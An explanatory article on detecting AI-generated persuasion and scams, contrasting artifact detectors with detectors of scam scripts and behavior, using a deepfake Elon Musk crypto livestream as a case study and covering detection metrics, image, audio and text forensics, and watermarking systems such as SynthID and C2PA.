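# Recognizing synthetic persuasion: generation artifacts versus scripts, tactics and behavior

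## What are the two ways of recognizing synthetic persuasion?

Synthetic persuasion content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or partly by AI and used to change what people believe or do. It includes honest advertising as well as fake investment videos and political propaganda. The AI model that produces the material is called its generator. The best-known kind of synthetic persuasion content is the deepfake, a recording or image in which AI makes a real person seem to say or do something they didn't.

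One way to recognize synthetic persuasion is to look for artifacts, the unintended traces that a generator leaves in its output, such as odd pixel statistics or unnatural frequencies in a voice. An artifact detector is software that uses these traces to assess whether a machine made an item. (Watermarks and provenance records also give evidence of origin, but they are not artifacts because people add them on purpose.) The other way is to look at what the content says and what the people behind it do. A content detector uses the script, persuasion tactics and requests to assess whether an item is deceptive or manipulative. Further evidence comes from behavioral signals, such as the reuse of one video on many channels, coordination between accounts, or a caller's refusal to let anyone verify who they are.

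### A fake Tesla broadcast

On October 15, 2026, Tesla presented a "flying" Roadster at a SpaceX test site in Texas. At the same time, scammers started a YouTube livestream imitating Tesla's official broadcast, Colliander reported in *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna* (2026), a Swedish business news article. In the stream, a deepfake of Elon Musk, shown next to wallet addresses and a QR code, promised to double any cryptocurrency that viewers sent. *Consumer Protection Tuesday*, a November 2026 post by the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, reports that the stream had more than 500,000 viewers and that hundreds of Coinbase customers tried to send the scammers millions of dollars within about two hours. The company says its defenses stopped about 91% of that money, or $4.7 million. Colliander calculates that roughly $465,000 would have gotten through, though Coinbase has not disclosed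 the amount.

An artifact detector would start with the face and the voice. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied similar Musk videos in 2024 and found that scammers generated the audio with AI and then altered the speaker's lip movements to match it. In such a video, the detector would examine the area around the mouth, the match between lips and sound, and the spectrum of the voice, since the rest of the frame may be genuine footage. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* includes an estimate from the security company Doppel that fewer than 10% of people can recognize an audio deepfake.

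A content detector would work from the transcript, and the script in this case is an old one. Engadget's *Deepfakes of Elon Musk are pushing crypto giveaway scams on YouTube Live* describes a 2024 stream in which an imitation of Musk's voice promised to "automatically send back double the amount of the cryptocurrency you deposited." The 2026 pitch was the same. Its strongest clue is the demand for money. Arntz (2026), in *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes, argues that a viewer does not need to decide whether every syllable is AI-generated, because the payment request is already a clear warning.

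Coinbase's own defense also looked for signs of a scam in the payment. CoinLab's *Coinbase says AI blocked $4.7M in deepfake Musk scam transfers* (2026) explains that the system scored outgoing transfers for brand impersonation, giveaway patterns and recently created wallet addresses. A separate AI agent then explained to customers how the scam worked and questioned them about the offer. None of these steps required analyzing the deepfake's images or sound. Checking passwords would not have helped, because the customers had logged in and approved the payments themselves.

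Earlier streams suggest what an investigator might find by examining the account that posted the video. In *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes a stream on an apparently hacked channel. It ran for more than seven hours, restarting every two hours with a countdown clock before the same deepfake loop. The security company Infoblox found one pre-recorded "live" video running on several hijacked channels at once. One copy showed 184,000 viewers, a number that Infoblox suspects the scammers inflated with bots. The 2026 stream's count of half a million viewers may be inflated too.

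In the Tesla case, the face, the pitch and the request all arrived in one video, but many scams are more spread out. Foran (2026), in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*, describes an 86-year-old woman who saw a Facebook advertisement with a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. It promised that the Bank of Canada would back an investment of $350. She paid, and a caller then told her the money had tripled. Over the following months she invested everything she had, including $300,000 from a mortgage on her condominium, while a fake account page showed her profits. The advertisement was the one clear opportunity for an artifact detector to catch the scam. She lost nearly all of the $900,000 afterward, through calls and an account page that may have involved no AI.

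### Machine-made content and deceptive content

People use the two methods to answer different questions. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (2022) lists the goals of its field as finding out whether someone manipulated an item, where they changed it, and with what tools or by whom, but does not include identifying intent to deceive. In *Detecting Deception, Not Deepfakes*, a 2026 position paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Ho, Khushu and Raza distinguish the question "was this generated by a machine?" from "is this being used to deceive someone?" An item can be machine-generated, used to deceive, both, or neither.

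| | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-made** | A cloned executive's voice orders a transfer | A labeled AI advertisement |
| **Not machine-made** | Real footage carries a false caption | An ordinary charity appeal |

Either method could catch the cloned executive. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026), a later version of the same paper, describes an invented video call in which the caller poses as the chief executive and wants a wire transfer before the end of the day. When the employee asks for the usual approval form, the caller says to skip the normal process, and when the employee wants to check with the finance chief, the caller says there is no time. An artifact detector could catch the fake voice or face, unless the generator is new to it or compression on the line has removed the traces. A content detector could catch the secrecy,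 the hurry and the refusal of a check, but it might well miss a patient caller who asks for something routine. In a real attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, the recipient stopped the attempt by asking a question that the impersonator could not answer.

An artifact detector used as a scam alarm would raise a false alarm on the labeled advertisement, which is synthetic but not deceptive. *From Celebrity Deepfakes to Avatar Farms, How Scammers Industrialize Trust* (Corrons, Chlumecký and Aldana Iuit, 2026) similarly notes that an AI avatar, a synthetic presenter, is not automatically a scam, since honest businesses can use one too. A content detector should let the advertisement through, but it might not, because the stock scam phrases the paper lists include "limited-time access", which plenty of honest marketing also uses.

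Real footage with a false caption, a common form of visual misinformation, causes the opposite error. An artifact detector misses the deception because no generator made the footage. Corrons and colleagues, who work for the security company Gen, have seen scammers lay a sales pitch over genuine interviews and product explainers, and hire actors to read scripts. (If the new narration comes from a voice generator, the video is partly synthetic, and an audio detector may still catch it.) A content detector does well against this kind of pitch, but much less well against a plain false caption, such as one that gives a new date and place for an old photograph of a flood. The caption may contain no pressure and no request, so exposing it requires knowing where the photograph came from.

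Content detectors are most likely to go wrong on charity appeals, which describe an urgent need, work on the reader's feelings and ask for money. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single tactic is deceptive in itself, so they look for several tactics that occur together and escalate, particularly when the speaker discourages verification. They also want every attack in a test set to have a harmless counterpart with the same urgency, authority or request for money. This proposal is sensible, but they have not shown that people can label these cues reliably.

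Researchers disagree somewhat about how much weight origin should carry, and the two versions of this paper differ on it too. In the earlier version, Ho and colleagues call the focus on synthetic media a "category error". They also argue that real deepfake attacks are stopped when a person notices something wrong in the context, and that automated forensics plays no meaningful role. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from incidents that reached the press, and a call that a filter silently blocks rarely does. In the later version, they limit their claim to interactive impersonation and fraud, and accept that classifying media by origin remains important for content moderation and forensic analysis. Origin matters to a court deciding whether a recording is genuine, but it is one clue among several for a bank employee on a video call.

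### How to measure a detector

Detectors of both types usually give each item a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system flags an item. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of target items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other items that it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the matching FPR. Coinbase's 91% is in effect a TPR measured in dollars instead of transfers, and a defense that blocked every outgoing payment would reach 100%.

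Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold the operator chooses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common (FPR = 1 − TPR). Guessing gives an EER of 50%. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% at its current threshold misses 10% of targets, so its EER must lie between 5% and 10%. The area under the curve (AUC) that plots TPR against FPR is the chance that a random target item scores above a random other item. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

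Neither EER nor AUC takes account of how rare the targets are. The base rate is the share of target items in the stream that the detector checks. If *b* is the base rate, then

share of flags that are right = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose the same detector checks 100,000 items, of which 1% are scams. It flags 900 of the 1,000 scams and 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 harmless items. About 15% of its 5,850 flags are correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

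| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

Ho and colleagues do the same calculation for a stronger defense that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs only 1% of legitimate interactions. At a base rate of 1%, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. At 0.1%, only 8.3% are, or about eleven false alarms for every attack it stops. The AUC would be identical at both base rates. To get back to about 47% at the lower base rate, the defense would have to disturb only 0.1% of legitimate interactions. The alternative is to raise the base rate by checking fewer things. Attacks are presumably more common among payments to brand-new wallets than among all the videos on YouTube, and a false alarm about a payment may require no more than a phone call.

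Comparing the two methods is complicated because artifact detectors look for machine-made content, while content detectors look for deceptive content. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 videos, 30,000 are machine-made, including all 1,000 scams. A perfect artifact detector flags exactly those 30,000, so as a test of origin it has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero. When it is used to detect scams, only about 3% of its flags are correct, and its FPR is 29%. Both scam-detection figures get worse as honest people use generators more, even if the detector still identifies machine-made videos perfectly.

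### Why detectors lose accuracy

The most important comparison is how well the two methods keep working as generators improve. The cleanest way to test this is to run frozen detectors on new content without retraining them. Ho and colleagues propose, but have not run, a related experiment that repeats the same scenarios under four conditions: no automated defense, media forensics alone, evidence from the interaction alone, and both together. Anyone who runs it will need to separate three causes of lost accuracy.

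Early face-swapping tools pasted a face into a frame and left irregularities along the edge. Many newer generators synthesize the entire frame, so their output lacks the pasted edges that some detectors learned to find. This change in the data is called generator shift. It happens even when no one is trying to defeat a detector.

*Deliberate evasion* means altering an item, or how it is made, to get past a detector. A scammer might process a video to hide its frequency patterns, or rewrite a script to avoid familiar phrases. How much accuracy the detector loses depends on what the attacker knows about it, and Ho and colleagues expect attackers to adapt once they learn what a system checks for. Ordinary handling can have a similar effect. Platforms re-encode uploaded videos, which weakens traces even when the uploader has nothing to hide, so a detector that did well on clean laboratory files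 will do worse on these from its first day in use.

*Changes in topic or script.* This is mainly a problem for content detectors. A system trained on cryptocurrency giveaways may not recognize a fake job interview. The Tesla case is a modest test of this, but accounts of it differ. Colliander writes that Coinbase's agent had no training on this type of scam. InternetUA's *ШІ-захист Coinbase заблокував переказ $4,7 млн шахраям із дипфейком Ілона Маска* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that the training data lacked this particular scenario, a giveaway tied to a product launch, but that the system recognized the promise to multiply money, the false urgency and the irreversible payment. The second account is more plausible because the same pitch was in circulation in 2024. If it is correct, the system recognized an old script used for a new occasion, which is easier than recognizing a new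 script.

A test set from this year's internet differs from an older one in all of these respects at once, so a drop in accuracy could be due to any of them. To isolate generator shift, a researcher has to keep topics and scripts fixed and change only the generator. This is fairly simple with images and sound but harder with text, because a better language model also writes different scripts.

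## How do detectors find traces of generation in images, sound, video and text?

A photograph records light that passed through a lens onto a sensor. An image generator computes pixels from patterns in its training data, and that computation leaves regularities that genuine photographs rarely have. Synthetic speech and text have their own regularities. Most current artifact detectors are neural networks that learn from labeled examples which regularities to use, so even their developers often can't tell which trace produced a given score. Knowing the main types of traces still helps explain when detectors fail.

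### Images

Face-swapping tools leave a detectable edge because the pasted face and the genuine frame were processed differently. The two differ slightly in noise, sharpness and color, and the tool usually blurs the seam to hide it. A detector can compare the noise on the two sides of a possible boundary and find an edge that a viewer would miss. Heavy compression or shrinking removes much of this difference. This clue is now useful mainly for face swaps and local edits, since fully synthetic frames have no seam.

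Fully synthetic images can still have unusual fine texture. A camera sensor adds random noise to every pixel, and the camera's processing leaves typical relationships between neighboring pixels. Image generators learn mostly to match what people can see, and may get this noise wrong. The difference is easiest to measure at full resolution, because shrinking an image averages neighboring pixels and removes some of the noise. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a detector on small crops encourages it to use local artifacts and noise patterns, while shrinking the whole image preserves the overall scene.

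Another trace comes from enlargement. Many generators first work on a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it in several steps, a process called upsampling. Each step fills in new pixels by applying the same small calculation all over the image, so the relationships between neighboring pixels repeat at regular intervals, such as every eight pixels. The pattern is usually too faint to see, but a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different widths, reveals it as peaks at regular positions in the frequency spectrum. A detector can measure those peaks or examine the relationships between neighboring pixels directly.

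Ordinary sharing badly damages these patterns. JPEG compression discards fine detail first and adds a regular pattern because it processes the image in blocks of eight by eight pixels. Resizing moves or blurs the peaks. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Artifacts*, measured the effect with 7,000 genuine and 7,000 synthetic images, first clean and then after random chains of uploads, screenshots, filters and stickers. NPR, a detector that examines upsampling traces, caught 95.5% of the clean synthetic images but also flagged 47% of the clean genuine ones, so it was unreliable even before sharing. After sharing, it caught only 37.9% of the synthetic images. SAFE, which uses frequency patterns, caught 24.5% before sharing and 0.3% after.

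### Modeling real images instead of known fakes

Liu and colleagues argue that detectors should learn what genuine photographs are like instead of memorizing the artifacts of known generators. Their method, Real-centric Envelope Modeling (REM), makes its own training examples from genuine photographs using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. REM therefore doesn't need fakes from other generators.

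1. REM compresses a genuine photograph, adds random noise to some of the numbers in the code, and rebuilds the image. The result shows the same scene, but its fine statistics are slightly off.
2. A classifier learns to separate the photographs from these near-copies. The two are so similar that the classifier has to draw its boundary close around the genuine images. An extra penalty keeps the boundary smooth.
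3. The system also processes each image together with a degraded copy, and a further penalty discourages the detector's internal measurements from shifting between the two.

In principle, REM should depend less on any one generator. A conventional detector learns the difference between photographs and the output of particular generators, so it may classify images from a new generator with different artifacts as real. REM draws its boundary around real photographs, so a fake should fall outside it no matter how it deviates. Real photographs also change less than generator output, because the physics of lenses and sensors stays the same. But phones increasingly use neural networks to sharpen and denoise pictures, so a detector may have to relearn what real photographs look like.

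A second doubt is that REM may have learned only to spot autoencoders, since all the near-copies come from one and many popular image generators contain a similar one. The results suggest that this is not the full explanation. On a benchmark of 17 generators, REM's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on fake images) was 97.9%, compared with 87.8% for the next-best method. It scored between 90% and 99.8% on seven older generators of a type that does not use such an autoencoder.

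In the 14,000-image test, which used newer generators, REM reached 91.3% on clean images and 84.2% after sharing. Some of its lead over older detectors comes from a better base network. The fairest comparison in the paper is with that same network trained with a large set of known fakes and the same simulated degradation. That version scored 86.2% on clean images and 73.4% on shared ones, about 5 and 11 points below REM. The 11-point advantage may not come entirely from modeling real images, because REM's score on shared images fell by 16.4 points when Liu and colleagues removed the third step.

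REM also wrongly flagged 14.7% of the genuine photographs after they had been shared. If 1% of the images on a platform were synthetic, only about 5% of the images REM flagged would be synthetic. REM outperforms earlier image detectors, but a platform could not act on its flags alone.

### Video

Early deepfake tools processed each frame separately, so small errors in lighting, skin texture or the outline of the face changed from one frame to the next. Viewers could sometimes see this as flicker. To measure flicker, a detector estimates how each part of the picture moved, shifts the previous frame to match, and checks how much the two frames still differ. The face in a synthetic video may also gradually turn into that of a slightly different person. To detect this identity drift, a face-recognition network converts the face in each frame into a list of numbers, which should stay similar if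 the same person is on screen throughout.

Newer video generators produce many frames together, so their videos flicker much less. Compression hides some of the remaining flicker because it stores most frames as changes from neighboring frames and drops the smallest changes. It can also add flicker to genuine video.

A real face also changes color with the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light, especially green. A detector averages the color of the forehead and cheeks in each frame, keeps only changes that repeat at a plausible heart rate, and checks whether different parts of the face agree. Early generators did not reproduce this signal.

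The color change is tiny, and compression, poor lighting or head movement can hide it in a genuine video, so a missing pulse is weak evidence of a fake. Finding a pulse proves little either, since a face swap built on genuine footage can carry over the color changes of the person who was filmed. The lip-synced Musk videos that Unit 42 studied are even harder for this method to detect, because scammers altered mainly the mouth and the rest of the face could keep its original pulse.

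### Sound

A spectrogram charts how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Many speech generators first predict a rough outline of the sound, then use a second program, a vocoder, to turn it into a waveform. The vocoder has to fill in the missing detail, so synthetic speech can look wrong on a spectrogram. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that older vocoders left breaks in the spectrum and errors in phase, the alignment of the sound's component waves. An ordinary spectrogram omits phase, so some detectors analyze the raw waveform instead.

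Newer speech generators leave different traces. Maya1, a 2025 system built on a language model, builds speech from a fixed set of codes. For every frame of audio it predicts seven codes at three levels of detail, from a coarse rhythm at about 12 steps a second to fine features at about 47. Rounding a voice to the nearest code leaves small errors, and the levels may not line up perfectly. MeloTTS, another recent system, enlarges a compact representation much as an image generator does, and this upsampling leaves periodic patterns in the high frequencies. Singh and colleagues at UncovAI, a company with its own detector, acknowledge that researchers have barely measured the traces of the newest architectures.

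Many audio detectors now start with a large speech model already trained on genuine recordings, instead of relying on a list of known flaws. One version of wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 436,000 hours of unlabeled speech, and OpenAI's Whisper learned to transcribe from 680,000 hours. A developer runs genuine and synthetic clips through the model and trains a classifier on the values its layers produce. The early layers respond more to the sound itself and the later ones more to the language, so a detector that combines them can pick up both a rough waveform and unnatural phrasing. In 2022, a detector built on wav2vec 2.0 reached an EER of 0.82% on a standard benchmark, although the benchmark contained older kinds of synthetic speech.

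Phone calls remove much of this evidence. A traditional phone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which cuts off the high-frequency patterns that a system like MeloTTS leaves. Mobile networks and messaging apps compress speech by sending a simplified description of the voice and rebuilding the sound at the other end. This discards fine detail and makes genuine voices sound processed, so a detector may miss fakes and raise more false alarms. Developers can train detectors on phone audio, but the detectors still have less evidence to use. This seriously limits the detection of voice-cloning scams, which often take place over the phone.

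### Text: how probable is each word?

In text, detectors look for traces of generation in the choice of words. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, describes common rules for picking that exclude unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the *k* most probable. As a result, AI-written text tends to consist of words that other language models also rate as likely. Detectors usually measure this with perplexity, an average of how improbable a passage is under a given model, and a low value suggests that a machine wrote the passage.

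Perplexity alone is easily misled, because the detector doesn't know the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Few texts put those words together, so the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human passage, even though a machine wrote it. Their test, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second language model. It divides how improbable the actual words are by how improbable a machine's choices would have been in the same places:

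score = Σᵢ −log *p*_A(*x*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ −*p*_B(*v*) log *p*_A(*v*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, *v* runs over all the tokens that could appear there, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the probabilities from models A and B.

For the next word in "the cat sat on the ...", suppose model A gives "mat" a probability of 1/2, "sofa" 1/4 and "roof" 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, these words score 1, 2 and 3. Model B gives "mat" a probability of 3/4 and "sofa" 1/4, so the expected score of a word generated by model B is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. If the writer chose "mat", the ratio of actual to expected score is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. If the writer chose "roof", it is 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. Binoculars adds up the actual and expected scores over the whole passage before dividing, and classifies passages with a ratio below about 0.9 as machine-written. The capybara text had a ratio of 0.73, so it was classified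 as machine-written.

*SPADE* (2026) explains that Fast-DetectGPT looks for passages whose wording is more probable than close alternatives. A newer test, NTS, scores a passage at a high and a low "temperature" (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are) and uses the difference between the two scores.

Hans and colleagues reported that the Binoculars detector caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The result was impressive, but the text came from GPT-3.5. The detector can also mistake a person's predictable writing for generated text, because it measures whether a language model could plausibly have produced a passage.

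### Text: trained classifiers and current scores

A trained classifier learns the differences between human and AI-written text from large collections of both, and its accuracy depends heavily on that training data. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested an open classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that it wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged 1% or less in every genre. Its developer keeps retraining it on difficult human passages to reduce false alarms.

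Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Some were written by humans before ChatGPT, and the rest were generated by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models either received a short, plain prompt or imitated a particular author's style after reading five of that author's passages.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Style-imitating AI passages missed |
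|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The misses were concentrated in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations or more. Pangram missed almost half of those generated by Gemini. Imitation is the more worrying condition for propaganda and fraud, because an impersonator has a reason to copy someone's style and needs only a few samples.

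General-purpose language models can now detect AI-written text as well as specialized detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single document and asked who wrote it, without providing web access or examples. On 24 collections of documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialized detector Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 55% accurate on a smaller sample, which is close to guessing. Memorized test data probably does not explain the improvement, since accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on stories that appeared after the models' training.

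These models can also output reasons for their classifications. For example, they list hedged assertions as signs of AI prose and openly stated morals as signs that an AI supplied the ideas. These clues are closer to meaning than pixel statistics are, but the models still use them to classify text by who wrote it.

### Short messages

Most of these scores come from passages of several hundred words, while a scam text or a social media comment may have twenty. Probability tests are much less reliable at that length because they average over tokens, and an average of a few tokens varies a lot. Ten coin flips quite often give 70% heads, while two hundred almost never do. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) reports that a threshold set for Binoculars on 200-token passages produced a false positive rate of 29% on 10-token passages. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought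 the rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only about 11% of the AI text at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. The AI text came from two small open models. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should report "insufficient evidence" when a passage is too short.

Trained classifiers do better, at least on familiar material. On scientific text, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.87 at 25 characters and 0.999 at 200 for a classifier trained on the same kind of text at the same length. Jabarian and Imas tested commercial detectors on passages of under 50 words. Among product reviews, Pangram missed at most 1.5% of those written by any one AI model and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human ones, while GPTZero missed up to 13%. Originality.ai did not score some passages because of their length. Pangram's results are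 good, but the AI models date from 2025 and the sample was small. Both studies also tested kinds of text that are longer and more carefully written than a typical scam message.

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that social media posts by smaller models were generally easier to detect than posts by larger ones, and that every detector tested was more accurate on longer posts.

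### Edited text

Many real texts are part human and part machine, and detection scores for them depend heavily on what counts as "AI-written". Desai and colleagues labeled a human text as AI prose if a language model had reworded it, even though the lightest edits in one collection changed only about 2% of the words. By that definition, the best model they tested, Claude Fable 5.2, classified 81% of these texts correctly. They did not score Pangram on these texts because it applies its AI-assisted label only after a certain amount of editing.

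For someone worried about false accusations, flagging human writing that an AI has lightly edited is an error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human research abstracts after an AI had lightly refined them, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Neither flagged any unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test of 81 essays which suggested that Turnitin may overstate students' light use of AI and understate heavy use.

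Detection is difficult partly because AI editing leaves less of a pattern than AI writing of a whole text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) still found some verbal habits in AI-edited text, such as "notably", which appeared 27 times as often as in human writing. Human editing can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts before and after professional language editing, and scores from 7 of 13 detectors shifted enough to matter in practice. Some detectors rated the edited versions as more machine-like, and others rated them as less.

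A more promising approach is to estimate how much an AI changed a text, and where. *MixDetect* (2026) assigns an editing score to every word. When it sorted whole texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.916 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect).

Some people try to avoid detection with "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to look human. Reports conflict on how well these work. According to The Decoder, Pangram 4 catches the AI component in 98.8% of texts from 13 common humanizers, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after humanization. Differences in the humanizers and detector versions may explain much of the gap. The choice of detector also matters. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that one humanizer barely affected Pangram but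 caused GPTZero to miss about half of the AI text or more in most genres.

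## How do watermarks and provenance records differ from accidental traces?

Developers usually remove artifacts when they can. A company that wants people to recognize its generator's output can instead mark it on purpose. A watermark is a software-readable signal hidden in the content. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how people edited it.

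### How a text watermark works

The simplest text watermark, which researchers published in 2023, slightly changes how a language model picks words.

1. The developer keeps a secret key, a long random number. Before the model picks each token, software combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favored tokens and the rest. The division looks random and changes as the text changes, so no word is always favored.
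2. The software makes the favored tokens somewhat more likely. Suppose "The weather today was cold and ..." could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". If the software multiplies the odds of the favored word by seven, its probability rises from 50% to about 88%.
3. To test a passage later, someone with the key repeats the division at each position and counts the favored tokens. This step doesn't require the language model.

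If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is favored at each step, a passage of *T* tokens written without the key should contain about γ*T* favored tokens. The test measures how far the actual count, *G*, exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

With *T* = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage should contain about 100 favored tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A count of 130 gives z = 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked passages would reach that count by chance. With 13 favored tokens out of 20, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked passages of that length would have at least as many.

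A watermark's operator can calculate the false-positive rate in advance. The calculation is only approximate, because the test counts the same evidence twice when a phrase repeats, unless it skips the repeats. Developers of artifact detectors have to measure the false-positive rate on human writing, and the rate may change with the genre.

A watermark is weaker when the model has little choice of words. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia" in the title of Isaac Newton's most famous book. If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9%, multiplying the odds of every alternative by seven raises their combined probability to only 0.7%, so the model will almost certainly write "Mathematica" whether or not the key favors it. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than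 essays, and a proofread text may carry almost none.

This greatly affects how much text a test needs. If 65% of the tokens are favored, z reaches 4 after about 180 tokens. If forced choices lower the share to 55%, it takes 1,600. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates the problem with a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily be swapped. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version and four in the unmarked one, but at least seven would match by chance in about 3.5% of unmarked paragraphs.

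### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the main watermarking system in use. Google uses it for images, video, audio and, since 2024, text from its Gemini models. By 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, reports that OpenAI has also adopted SynthID for its images. Anthropic's text watermark for Claude is a version of SynthID-Text, the text component of SynthID.

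SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. The model draws several candidates according to its usual probabilities. A key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a random-looking score, and the candidates compete in pairs over several rounds until one remains. A detector with the key checks whether a passage's tokens score higher than chance. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same, so the tournament doesn't affect the choice.

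Averaged over all possible keys, each word is as likely as it would be without the watermark. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows pi can later recognize the sequence.

Google DeepMind tested whether its watermark affects quality by adding it to some of Gemini's answers in an experiment covering about 20 million responses. Users' ratings showed no statistically significant difference between answers with and without the watermark. This is good evidence that readers don't mind it, but the experiment did not measure how often a detector finds the watermark after people have edited and shared the text. Anthropic has not published its exact settings, so outsiders can't calculate how long a passage the Claude test needs.

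### Images and sound

Many image watermarks use two neural networks that developers train together. One makes tiny changes to the pixels, and the other learns to read the hidden signal after simulated compression, resizing and cropping, so the training favors signals that survive. The upsampling patterns that artifact detectors look for were not optimized this way, which is partly why ordinary sharing damages them so badly.

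SynthID's image watermark uses this design and spreads the signal across the whole picture, so a cropped piece still contains some of it. According to Google's 2025 technical report, it still works after JPEG compression, screenshots and moderate cropping. Other methods build the watermark into the generator. Stable Signature, for example, retrains the last part of the generator so that every picture it produces carries the signal. Its developers could still identify more than 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their content, at a false-positive rate below one in a million. These are developers' results under known kinds of damage, and a determined attacker may damage the watermark more.

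Audio watermarks hide a signal where louder sounds mask it from the ear. The AudioSeal watermark can show which parts of a recording carry it, which would help locate one cloned sentence in an otherwise genuine interview. However, independent tests have found that attackers can effectively remove current audio watermarks that software adds after generation.

### Signed provenance records

The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a program saves a file under this standard, it writes a short record of what made or changed the content. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a private key. Another program can later recalculate the hash and check the signature. A mismatch shows that someone changed the file or the record after signing.

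Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the same standard, so a record can support the authenticity of a genuine photograph as well as identify a synthetic one. A generator's watermark can only identify synthetic images. But the record is stored alongside the picture in the file, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file carelessly. Someone can also add a false caption to a picture with a valid signature.

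### Why a watermark can survive better generators

If a generator's output had exactly the same statistics as human writing or genuine photographs, an artifact detector could do no better than chance. A watermark test could still work, because it checks for agreement with a secret key rather than signs that the content is artificial. The developer can also add the same watermark to each new model. In text, model improvements could weaken the signal only by making models more certain of their next word.

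Watermarks and provenance records can also be lost or hard to detect. Anthropic says light editing probably leaves enough of Claude's watermark to detect, while a complete rewrite removes it. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists heavy paraphrasing, mixing with other text, very short passages and lost metadata among the reasons a check may find nothing. The text watermark is unreliable on six older Claude models under some settings.

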